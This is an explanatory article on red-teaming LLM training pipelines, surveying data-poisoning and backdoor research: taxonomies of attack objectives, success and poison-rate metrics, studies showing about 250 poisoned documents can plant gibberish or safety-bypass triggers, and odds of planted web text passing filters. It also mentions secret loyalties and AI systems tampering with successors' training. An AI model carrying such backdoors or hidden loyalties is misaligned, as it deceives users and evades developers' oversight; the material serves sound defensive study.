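# Attack objectives in red-teaming of language model training pipelines

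## What is being attacked, and how attack objectives are classified

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data, not from rules written by engineers. The training pipeline is the full process of producing a model: collecting the data, several rounds of training, and the code and people involved in each. Someone who can tamper with part of this process may be able to change how the finished model behaves. Researchers study this danger by playing the attacker, deliberately corrupting the training of a test model and measuring the effects.

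An attack objective is the change an attacker wants in the finished model. Public studies have tested hidden triggers, slanted opinions, concealed loyalties, failures on long inputs, higher running costs and data theft. These have little in common except that each involves interfering with training, so when a developer reports having tested a pipeline against attack, we learn little unless we know which objectives the testers tried.

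Red-teaming means testing a system by having a friendly team attack it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For language models, the term usually means trying prompts on a finished model to find one that gets a forbidden answer. Red-teaming the training pipeline starts earlier. The tester alters the training data, the training code or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), lets training finish, and then questions the model. Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they require, with prompts at one end and training data and weights at the other.

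A successful prompt attack exposes a weakness left by the developer's own training, whereas a successful pipeline attack introduces one. The tester of a pipeline attack therefore knows exactly what to look for, but someone examining the model later would not. Pipeline attacks are also more expensive to test, because each trial requires training a model. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the US government organise exercises of this kind, in which private security companies would try to poison the most advanced models while teams from the intelligence agencies test the infrastructure around them.

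### The stages of training, and who can reach them

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer gathers text, much of it from the public internet, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains it on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores.

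*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the order of training stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. In the last two stages, OpenAI used human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high scores. Newer pipelines often train the main model directly on the preferences and keep reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

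Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) singles out pretraining for this reason, since attacks on later stages assume access that an arbitrary web user does not have. However, Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outside attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters, enters the training run, or has the intended influence if it does. They report one case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories in 2025. By their account, this gave users a way around the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

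Whether an attacker needs internal access to poison fine-tuning data depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. Banerjee and Aarne treat attacks on any stage after pretraining as requiring an insider, because most of the data used there comes from private sources, and their summary diagram lists internal access as a requirement. That seems right for a large developer guarding its own data, but too strong as a general rule. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the victim is a practitioner who adapts an openly available model using instruction data from a public repository or an outside vendor. An attacker can supply that data without internal access.

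Preference training depends on human raters, who are often neither fully insiders nor fully outsiders. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a malicious annotator reversed preference labels. The resulting models gave noticeably longer answers, but their behavior on prompts the attack didn't target was little harmed. Ordinary users can also have some influence if a developer trains on their ratings, an exception Banerjee and Aarne note in a footnote. When reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program scores, the exposure shifts towards the code for the training environments and scoring programs. Vassilev and colleagues include control of source code, including third-party libraries, among an attacker's possible capabilities.

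The final target is the model file itself. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) name poisoned datasets and tampered pretrained models, both uploaded for others to download, as two commonly exploited points of entry. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about an intruder who trains a corrupted copy elsewhere and replaces the real model with it.

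The same report rates nation-states as the most likely attackers, with insiders and terrorist groups noticeably less likely. The insiders it considers range from junior engineers with access to the training data to chief executives with the authority to override security controls. It also includes AI systems, which might one day tamper with the training of their successors. It gives less weight to ordinary criminals because ransomware pays better.

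### Route, activation and effect

Discussions of pipeline attacks tend to list backdoors, behavioural divergence, data poisoning and long-context corruption. Behavioural divergence and long-context corruption are working labels, not standard terms. The first covers any departure from the conduct the developer intended. The second covers attacks that are triggered by the length of the input or that degrade performance on long inputs. The four terms classify attacks by different criteria, which are how the attacker gets in, when the behaviour appears, and what the behaviour consists of.

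| Label | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The route: the attacker supplied or altered training data | When the behaviour appears and what it is |
| Backdoor | The activation: the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present | How the attacker got in and what the behaviour is |
| Behavioural divergence | The effect, loosely: the model departs from its intended conduct | How the attacker got in and when the behaviour appears |
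| Long-context corruption | The activation if length sets off the fault; the effect if long inputs are what suffers | How the attacker got in |

Suppose a company that makes hiking boots puts pages on the web, and a developer's crawler collects them for pretraining. The finished model recommends that company's boots whenever a conversation turns to mountain walking, but behaves normally on every other subject. The route is web text that entered at pretraining, the activation is the topic of mountain walking, and the effect is praise for a brand. Three of the four labels fit this attack: it is data poisoning, a backdoor, and behaviour the developer did not intend.

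Each part can also change independently. A bribed annotator who ranks answers could aim for the same praise on the same topic by a different route. The same web pages might make the model praise the boots in every conversation, which would be a plain bias because nothing activates it. Or the topic might stay the same while the model gives dangerous advice about weather instead of recommending boots. A tester who examined only the original version would have learned about one combination, but might still mark "backdoors" and "data poisoning" as done.

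Real studies include attacks close to this example but label them differently. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes an attack in which any mention of a particular famous person, with no added code word, makes the model respond negatively. *ToxScreen* classifies this as a backdoor. Sun and colleagues study models that slip a chosen name, place or year into their output whenever they perform a certain kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. They distinguish this from a backdoor because the prompt needs no special pattern. In both designs, an ordinary feature of the request switches the behaviour on. If a trigger is any input feature that does this, whether a code word, a topic, a task or a length, then both are backdoors. This broad definition is more useful because an innocent user can set off a topic trigger by accident but is very unlikely to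 type a secret password.

### Sorting by harm

Information security has an older scheme that classifies attacks by what the victim loses. An attack violates confidentiality if it exposes a secret, integrity if it alters a system without authorization, and availability if it keeps people from using the system. Banerjee and Aarne's AI examples are, respectively, stealing a model's weights, planting a backdoor, and knocking out a data centre with a flood of traffic. They think companies will protect availability anyway, because outages cost them money, but that integrity gets too little attention.

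Vassilev and colleagues use the same scheme with two changes. They say "privacy" where others say "confidentiality", following the field's habit of using the word for both stealing facts about a model and exposing its training data. For generative systems, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around restrictions set by the system's owner. The boot company's attack is an integrity violation on this scheme, because the model still works and reveals no secrets, but its output now serves someone else.

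The scheme classifies harms, and using it to classify techniques leads to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues classify backdoors in language models in general as integrity attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, list backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, and data poisoning under both availability and integrity, because one technique can serve several goals. The NIST approach is better because a backdoor can also cause a privacy harm, for example by making a model reveal private text when triggered.

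Taxonomies disagree about how to classify attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run. The NIST taxonomy classifies them as availability attacks, because users lose timely access. Banerjee and Aarne classify them as integrity attacks. They divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Both classifications are coherent. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from unauthorised modification, so any successful attack on the training pipeline violates it, whatever the symptoms. That is a good reason to protect the pipeline, but it doesn't help much in telling objectives apart. The NIST taxonomy is more useful for that because it considers what users lose.

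Banerjee and Aarne also rank subversion by sophistication, from systematic political bias through basic backdoors to secret loyalties. They consider bias the least worrying because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. This is true of a bias that is always active, but the hiking boots example doesn't fit the ranking because its bias is activated by a backdoor. An evaluator could ask a thousand questions about politics or kitchen appliances and see nothing wrong.

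### Sorting by breadth

A 2026 classification deals with activation more directly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) examines models that advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The principal could be a state, a company or a single executive. The accompanying post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, and places such models on two scales.

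Activation breadth measures how much of the model's use the loyalty affects. At the narrow end, the loyalty activates only on a specific token, password or signal from the environment. At the broad end, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth (action breadth) measures how much the model chooses its own actions. At the narrow end, it does one thing the attacker chose in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code. At the broad end, it chooses whatever action would best serve the principal in the circumstances.

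A conventional backdoor is narrow in both activation and action. A model that is triggered by a password but then uses its own judgement is narrow in activation and broad in action. A model that works a single slogan into every conversation is broad in activation and narrow in action. Our boot-recommending model has a narrow action and intermediate activation, because its trigger is a topic, which comes up in far more conversations than a password does but far fewer than all of them.

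*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes attacks along the action scale by who chooses the behaviour. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses it during training, and the model only has to connect a cue with a response. In a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, and the model has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action. The model therefore needs to be much more capable. A broad loyalty also defeats search methods that look for a fixed link between cue and response, since there may be no such link. But defenders have fewer possibilities to consider, because the number of plausible principals is limited, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. Experiments so far, such as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), have tested only narrow loyalties,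 and whether current methods can produce broad ones is an open question.

Neither scale covers how the attacker carries out the attack or how much harm it does. A narrow backdoor in software that runs a power station could do more damage than a broad loyalty to a shoe manufacturer.

### The parts of a poisoning attack

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more fine-grained scheme. Researchers used the same words for different things in the 65 papers it covers. "Stealthy" could mean that a poisoned text is hard to spot or that the attacker needs few poisoned texts. Some researchers used "poisoning" to mean supplying bad data to a victim who then trains the model, which the review calls data poisoning. Others meant training a bad model and passing it on, which the review calls model poisoning.

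It describes every attack by four components. The poison set is the examples the attacker chooses to modify. The trigger function is the change the attacker makes to those examples so that a model learns to associate something in the input with the poison behaviour. The poison behaviour is the intended change in output. Deployment covers whether the attack reaches its victim through data or through a model, and whether the attacker must modify the input once the model is in use.

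For the first three components, the review distinguishes concrete versions from what it calls meta versions. A concrete trigger is a fixed edit to the text, while a meta-trigger is a property the text must have, such as a style or a subject. Similarly, inserting a set word is a concrete behaviour, while sounding favourable is a meta-behaviour. In these terms, the boot attack has a poison set defined by subject, a meta-behaviour (praise), and data poisoning as its deployment. It uses what the review calls an identity trigger, which means the attacker changes nothing in the user's prompt and the behaviour appears on inputs that already belong to the chosen kind. This category also covers the task-based attacks of Sun and colleagues, whether or not they count as backdoors.

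The framework does not fit language model training perfectly, because it grew out of research on classifiers, programs that attach a label to an input. It describes an attacker who changes an example and its label, but a web page in a pretraining corpus has no label. The review adapts the old vocabulary better than most, and it notes a gap in the literature: nearly all the attacks it found add or replace text, and very few delete any.

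### What studies measure

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's behaviour appears. The review by Fendley and colleagues writes it as an average, which in simplified form is

$$\text{ASR}(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the poisoned model, the $x_i$ are $N$ test inputs that contain the trigger, and $F$ is a scoring rule that gives 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. In some studies, $F$ also takes values in between, for behaviours such as rudeness that come in degrees.

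Success rates depend heavily on the success rule $F$, and each study defines its own. Sun and colleagues search the output for the planted word. *ToxScreen* matches text for one of its four objectives, and for its attack on a famous person it uses a second language model to judge the sentiment towards that person. A success rate of 70% under one rule is therefore not comparable with 70% under another. In the boots example, a rule that counts brand mentions would score "avoid these boots" as a success, while a sentiment judge would not. Reported rates also differ depending on whether a study gives an average or a worst case. Across twelve models, Sun and colleagues report a mean success rate of 38.8% over all their configurations, and 91.5% for the single most vulnerable one.

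The poison rate is the attacker's share of the training data:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D_{\text{train}}|}$$

The poisoned share of a dataset depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker contributes ten examples to a set of about a thousand, or 1%. The same examples make up 1.8% of the tokens in a representative configuration, because they are longer than average. A share can also mislead when datasets differ greatly in size. One percent of a pretraining corpus is a vast amount of text, and for some attacks the number of poisoned documents predicts success better than their proportion.

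Persistence is the survival of the behaviour through whatever happens to the model next. Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate after a modification $\delta$:

$$P_\delta = \text{ASR}\big(\delta(M)\big)$$

The $\delta$ might be further training on clean data, a defence intended to remove backdoors, or a move to a new task. A claim that a backdoor "persists" is therefore incomplete unless it states what the backdoor persisted through and the success rate beforehand. A 40% success rate after clean training is a robust result if the rate started at 45%, but a much weaker one if it started at 95%. Of the 65 papers in the review, 23 looked at persistence through further fine-tuning and 35 at persistence against defences.

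These numbers are hard to interpret without measurements on clean inputs, which lack the trigger. If the model praises the boots in 90 of 100 conversations about mountain walking but also in 85 of 100 about tax returns, the topic has little effect, and the model has a general tendency that any user would notice rather than a backdoor. The results also need to be compared with those of a model that never saw the planted pages. If that model praises the same boots in 60 of the 100 walking conversations because they are good boots, the attack accounts for perhaps 30 of the 90.

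Sun and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which the planted content appears on the target task but not on other tasks. They call its frequency on other tasks the spillover rate, which averaged 0.47% but reached 6.6% in one configuration. The models produced none of the planted content on those other tasks before fine-tuning, so the researchers could attribute all of the spillover to the poison.

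The other reason for testing clean inputs is to check that the model still performs its ordinary tasks. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measures this with clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, and observes that an effective backdoor keeps it high. If an attack badly damages ordinary performance, the developer will notice and discard the model. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned models differed from the originals by an average of one percentage point across three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so someone who checked those scores before downloading a model would have had no reason to suspect it.

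## Four objectives tested through pretraining data, and gibberish output tested at larger scale

Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning one, so early poisoning experiments mostly attacked the later stages of training, and researchers had to guess what poisoning the pretraining data would do. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on poisoned text, turned them into chatbots with clean data, and checked how much of the attacker's behaviour remained. Much of the later work on pretraining attacks uses an objective from this study or challenges one of its assumptions.

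The attacker in the study can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. They do not know the model's design, cannot choose when in training the documents appear, and cannot influence the later stages. The planted text makes up 0.1% of the tokens, which in a trillion-token corpus would be a billion tokens, a lot of text to slip in. The team defends the figure by pointing to Wikipedia. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of the English edition in the copies that developers download, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the collection from which the team drew its data. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could alter a little under 0.3% of the collection.

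The team trained a separate set of models for each objective, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens per model. It then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using only clean conversations to make the model helpful and harmless.

### How the study scored each objective

In the gibberish attack, which the team calls denial of service, a trigger in the prompt makes the model reply with meaningless characters. The team suggests that a publisher might want this to keep chatbots from using its articles. If the publisher put the trigger on its pages, any poisoned model that retrieved one of those pages would reply with gibberish.

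To decide whether a reply is gibberish, the study uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues used a separate, unpoisoned model to measure the perplexity of each reply, and they counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100. A reply would have a perplexity of exactly 100 if the model gave each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 100. Ordinary prose scores low because each word makes the next fairly predictable, and random characters score high.

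A chatbot's prompt often contains more than the user typed, such as a company's confidential instructions or a private document. In the prompt-revealing attack, the trigger makes the model repeat all of it. The score is the share of the prompt's tokens that reappear in the reply in their original order. Because a real attacker could ask many times, the team sampled ten replies to each prompt and kept the one that leaked the most, which it did not do for the gibberish score.

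The third attack is meant to override the safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complies when the trigger is present. The team gave each model a standard set of harmful requests and used a classifier to label the replies safe or unsafe.

The attack on beliefs has no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to favour one product over its competitor, or to hold a false belief such as that Europe is larger than Africa, whoever is asking. The team wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each with two possible answers, and counted a success when the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability. This measure is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive, because it counts a model that favours the false answer by 51 to 49 the same as one that favours it by 99 to 1, although users of the first would get the true answer about half the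 time. Since there is no trigger to remove, the only baseline is a model trained without the planted text.

| Objective | Trigger | Measure of success | Result after clean training, at a 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish output | Yes | Share of replies with perplexity above 100 | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt repeated, best of ten replies | Persisted, most clearly in larger models |
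| Bypassing safety training | Yes | Share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier marks unsafe | No measurable increase |
| Changed beliefs | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer is more probable | Persisted as a consistent tilt |

### What survived clean training

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks meet this lenient standard, though their results differ a good deal in strength.

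The gibberish attack worked almost perfectly. Some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, but were as fluent as clean models when it was absent, so a developer running ordinary tests would not have noticed the attack.

Clean models also leak their prompts when someone asks cleverly, so to test the prompt-revealing attack, the team compared poisoned models that saw the trigger with clean models given a handwritten extraction prompt. The handwritten prompt did better in the smallest model, but the backdoor leaked more in the larger ones, and its advantage there grew as the attacker sampled more replies. A likely reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to repeat a prompt exactly.

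The belief attack made models of every size more likely to favor the attacker's answers, on both products and facts. Its effect was much weaker than that of the gibberish attack, which almost always worked, but the belief attack reached every user who asked about the subject.

The safety bypass failed. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe replies than clean ones. The team found that the models had not reliably learned the behaviour in the first place, so the failure can't simply be credited to safety training. The planted documents had still changed the models, but not in the way the attacker wanted. When the trigger appeared, the models often drifted into incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes the bypass as persisting less strongly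 than the other attacks. That is milder than the original finding, and it blurs the difference between a behaviour that clean training removed and one the model never learned. Removal would be some evidence that clean training protects, but a failure to learn the behaviour is very little evidence either way.

It also leaves open whether a more capable model would have learned to comply with harmful requests. The team trained its models for only about 5% of the full training run of OLMo, the open model whose design it copied. On eight standard tests, its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51%, against 63% for the fully trained original. Complying with a harmful request requires writing a sensible answer to it, and these models may have been too weak to do that. The team thinks a more capable model might learn to comply if given enough poisoned data.

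Each trial required another pretraining run, so the team searched for the lowest effective poison rate only with gibberish, its most potent attack. It lowered the rate in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. Results at 0.01% were much the same as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, the attack still clearly survived both stages of clean training. This result does not establish how much poison the other objectives would need.

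### Fixing the number of documents

A share of the corpus is an odd measure of an attacker's resources, because attackers write documents and usually don't know how large the corpus will be. The first study also trained all its models on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally train larger models on more; a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the corpus, poisoning a large model would take an enormous amount of text, so the growth of training data would offer some protection.

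In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how a fixed number of poisoned documents affects models as the training corpus grows. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the amount of text recommended by the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training data. They repeated each combination three times, producing 72 models trained on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

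The objective was again gibberish, and the measure was again perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then took the difference between the average perplexities. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. This measures how badly the text breaks down on average, whereas the earlier study counted how many replies broke down. A few extremely garbled passages could raise the average while the rest stayed readable, but with rises of more than 200, that seems unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

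The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but this gave it no visible protection. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. By that point, they had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents.

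To check that gibberish was not a special case, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the middle of its published training run, mixing in poisoned text at rates from 0.1% to 5%. They measured success directly, as the share of triggered passages in which the language changed. Runs with very different poison rates reached similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The team also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it. Poisoning made the model somewhat more likely to react to these lookalikes, but further training on clean text soon corrected that.

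In the fine-tuning experiments, the team tested a more worrying behaviour by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. A language model judged whether each reply complied. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same pattern held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In the language-switching version of that experiment, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. That range is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

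The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate is fairly described as "near-constant." In the fine-tuning experiments it grew slightly with dataset size, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of that size, according to equations the team fitted to their measurements. They warn that small changes in the data could have produced different equations, so the exact form deserves little weight. In the pretraining runs on Pythia, they found no dependence on dataset size.

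### What a constant count does to the share

The arithmetic is short. If an attacker plants $k$ documents with an average length of $\ell$ tokens in a corpus of $D$ tokens, the poison rate, counted in tokens, is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{k\,\ell}{D}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In the smallest corpus, of 6 billion tokens, that is 0.007%. In the largest, of 260 billion, it is 0.00016%. The corpus has grown about 43 times, and since the top of the fraction has stayed the same, the share has shrunk about 43 times. (Souly and colleagues speak of a factor of more than 20 because they start from the 600-million-parameter model with its full 12 billion tokens.)

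| Corpus | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.007% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 0.007% | 250 |
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 500 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 10,800 |

These experiments suggest that 250 poisoned documents are enough even for the largest corpus. If success depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, an attacker would need nearly 11,000, as the last column shows, and more for each later generation of models. A larger corpus also draws on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to plant the documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. That seems right for planting a simple backdoor during pretraining, at least up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't follow that backdoors get easier to plant in finished products, because later training may remove them.

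The first study's results are consistent with this, although its researchers measured poisoned data as a share of the corpus. In its corpus of 100 billion tokens, the attack clearly worked at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but did not clearly work at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly's team succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The agreement is only rough, because the documents in the two studies differed in form and length, but in both studies the threshold for gibberish was in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

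The poisoned share of the training data still matters for some questions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's general quality declines as that share rises. The share is the natural measure there because poisoned text competes with clean text. At least one attack on a model's opinions also seems to depend on the share rather than the number of poisoned documents.

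### Does gibberish stand in for worse behaviour?

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A safety bypass cannot be measured that early, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse anything and will normally continue a harmful text. The backdoor becomes visible only after safety training, when the model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Each trial of a safety bypass therefore needs a complete pretraining run followed by complete safety training. This is a good practical reason to study gibberish, but it means that the largest experiment tests one of the less harmful objectives.

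Gibberish is probably also one of the easiest behaviours to learn. No particular output is correct, so the model only has to abandon its usual predictions when it sees the trigger. To bypass its safety training, a model has to recognise the trigger, understand the request and write a competent answer. The difference in difficulty may be large. At a 0.1% poison rate, the models in the first study saw 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish in the later experiments, and still did not learn the bypass. The models' weakness may explain part of this, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that 250 documents would be enough for every objective.

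The bypass worked in fine-tuning, but that result does not settle the question for pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to answer questions and to refuse when appropriate, so the poisoned examples only had to add an exception. Poisoned pretraining text has to instil the behaviour in a model that is still learning to write.

The evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data is fairly broad, covering gibberish, language switching and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) adds a backdoor that makes a model misuse its software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. The separate claim that the required number is about 250 has weaker support. No *SilentCall* run succeeded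 with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half the data, although success required a 90% attack success rate and a looser threshold might have lowered the figure. The evidence against the 250 figure is stronger for pretraining attacks on agents, where *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports no success from 250 documents after any later stage of training.

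The objectives had no consistent order from easy to hard across models, so a result for one objective on one model gave little basis for predicting the next. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that stops a model from refusing worked in 72 to 82% of cases in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but was weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. The 8-billion model was the most susceptible to that backdoor, yet a backdoor that causes misclassification succeeded only 2 to 15% of the time in it and almost every time in smaller models. A third backdoor, which changes the sentiment of the output, worked in several models but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

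In its announcement, Anthropic limits the near-constant finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also say that they studied a narrow range of backdoors, that more complex behaviour might need more data, and that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic safety training.

Their own evidence on whether the backdoors survive further training is mixed. In the language-switching experiments, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. When they fine-tuned Llama on poisoned examples and then on clean ones, the safety bypass had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. They also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia, and about a hundred such examples brought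 it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This simulation is favorable to the defender in one respect, because the corrective training targeted language, the same behavior the attacker had tampered with. That is realistic for a safety bypass, since every developer trains against harmful compliance, but a developer has no comparable reason to train against a preference for one brand of printer. In the first study, gibberish output survived ordinary fine-tuning and preference training at a poisoning rate close to what 250 documents would supply. Nobody has yet planted a small, fixed number of gibberish documents in corpora of increasing size and then trained each resulting model into a finished chatbot.

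Zhang and colleagues propose that developers insert harmless backdoors into their large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check at the end which ones remain. This would test the actual pipeline at full scale, which no outside laboratory can afford to do.

### Whether planted text reaches real training data

All these experiments begin with the poison already in the corpus. Two studies from 2026 examine how often planted text gets that far.

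In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for text from tools that opponents of AI already run against crawlers. Some of these tools waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. One service supplies text and code with deliberate errors, in the hope that models will learn from it. In Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, they found 564 distinct documents from three such sites, collected between January and June 2026. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, and found one maze page from 2025.

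Comparing the 564 documents in Common Crawl with the 250 in the laboratory means little, because the laboratory documents all taught the same link between one trigger and one behaviour, while those in Common Crawl have no common trigger. All but 14 of the Common Crawl documents came from mazes, whose purpose is to waste resources. The team did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The discovery does show that hostile text gets into the archive, and that at least one page got through the filters into a dataset people train on.

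The filters removed little of the faulty code. Human reviewers found errors in two thirds of a sample of it, yet 93.6% passed a published filtering process for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Between 0.1% and about half of the service's prose passed, depending on the filtering process. Such filters check whether a document looks well formed, and most of these documents do. Perplexity detects gibberish very well but does not help here, because the faulty prose had a lower median perplexity (31) than genuine web text in FineWeb (42).

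Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for a different route, the comments that strangers can leave on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities. About 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of planted comments would survive the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents would pass the filters:

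$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the corpus, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset whose filters the team used. Getting 250 such documents into a corpus would therefore take far more than 250 comments, and the team estimates that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. They simulated all of this without posting anything on real sites, and they note that defences against automated comments could make the true odds lower.

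Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, a stage that the earlier experiments left out. In the same study, Graf and colleagues ran planted text for all four of the original objectives through such a rewrite. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the prompt-repeating pattern in 1.0%. In the safety-bypass documents, the harmful content usually survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims meant to change a model's beliefs, which need no trigger and consist of ordinary sentences, survived in 65%. If a developer rewrote its whole corpus this way, about three of 250 gibberish documents would come through intact, so gibberish would be close to the least practical objective despite having the strongest laboratory results.

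Even when poisoned text gets into the corpus, later fine-tuning can remove most of its effect. The team also pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another. At a 0.1% poison rate, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the bias, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. Zhang and colleagues had found that the effects of belief manipulation persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after preference training. The two studies used different data, comparisons and fine-tuning, and neither explains why their results differ.

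## A backdoor that makes a coding agent run an attacker's command

The attacks described so far affect only the text a model produces. A chatbot that produces gibberish wastes its user's time, and one that favours a false answer misleads readers, though they can still check the answer elsewhere. If a chatbot recommends a destructive command, the command does no damage until somebody runs it.

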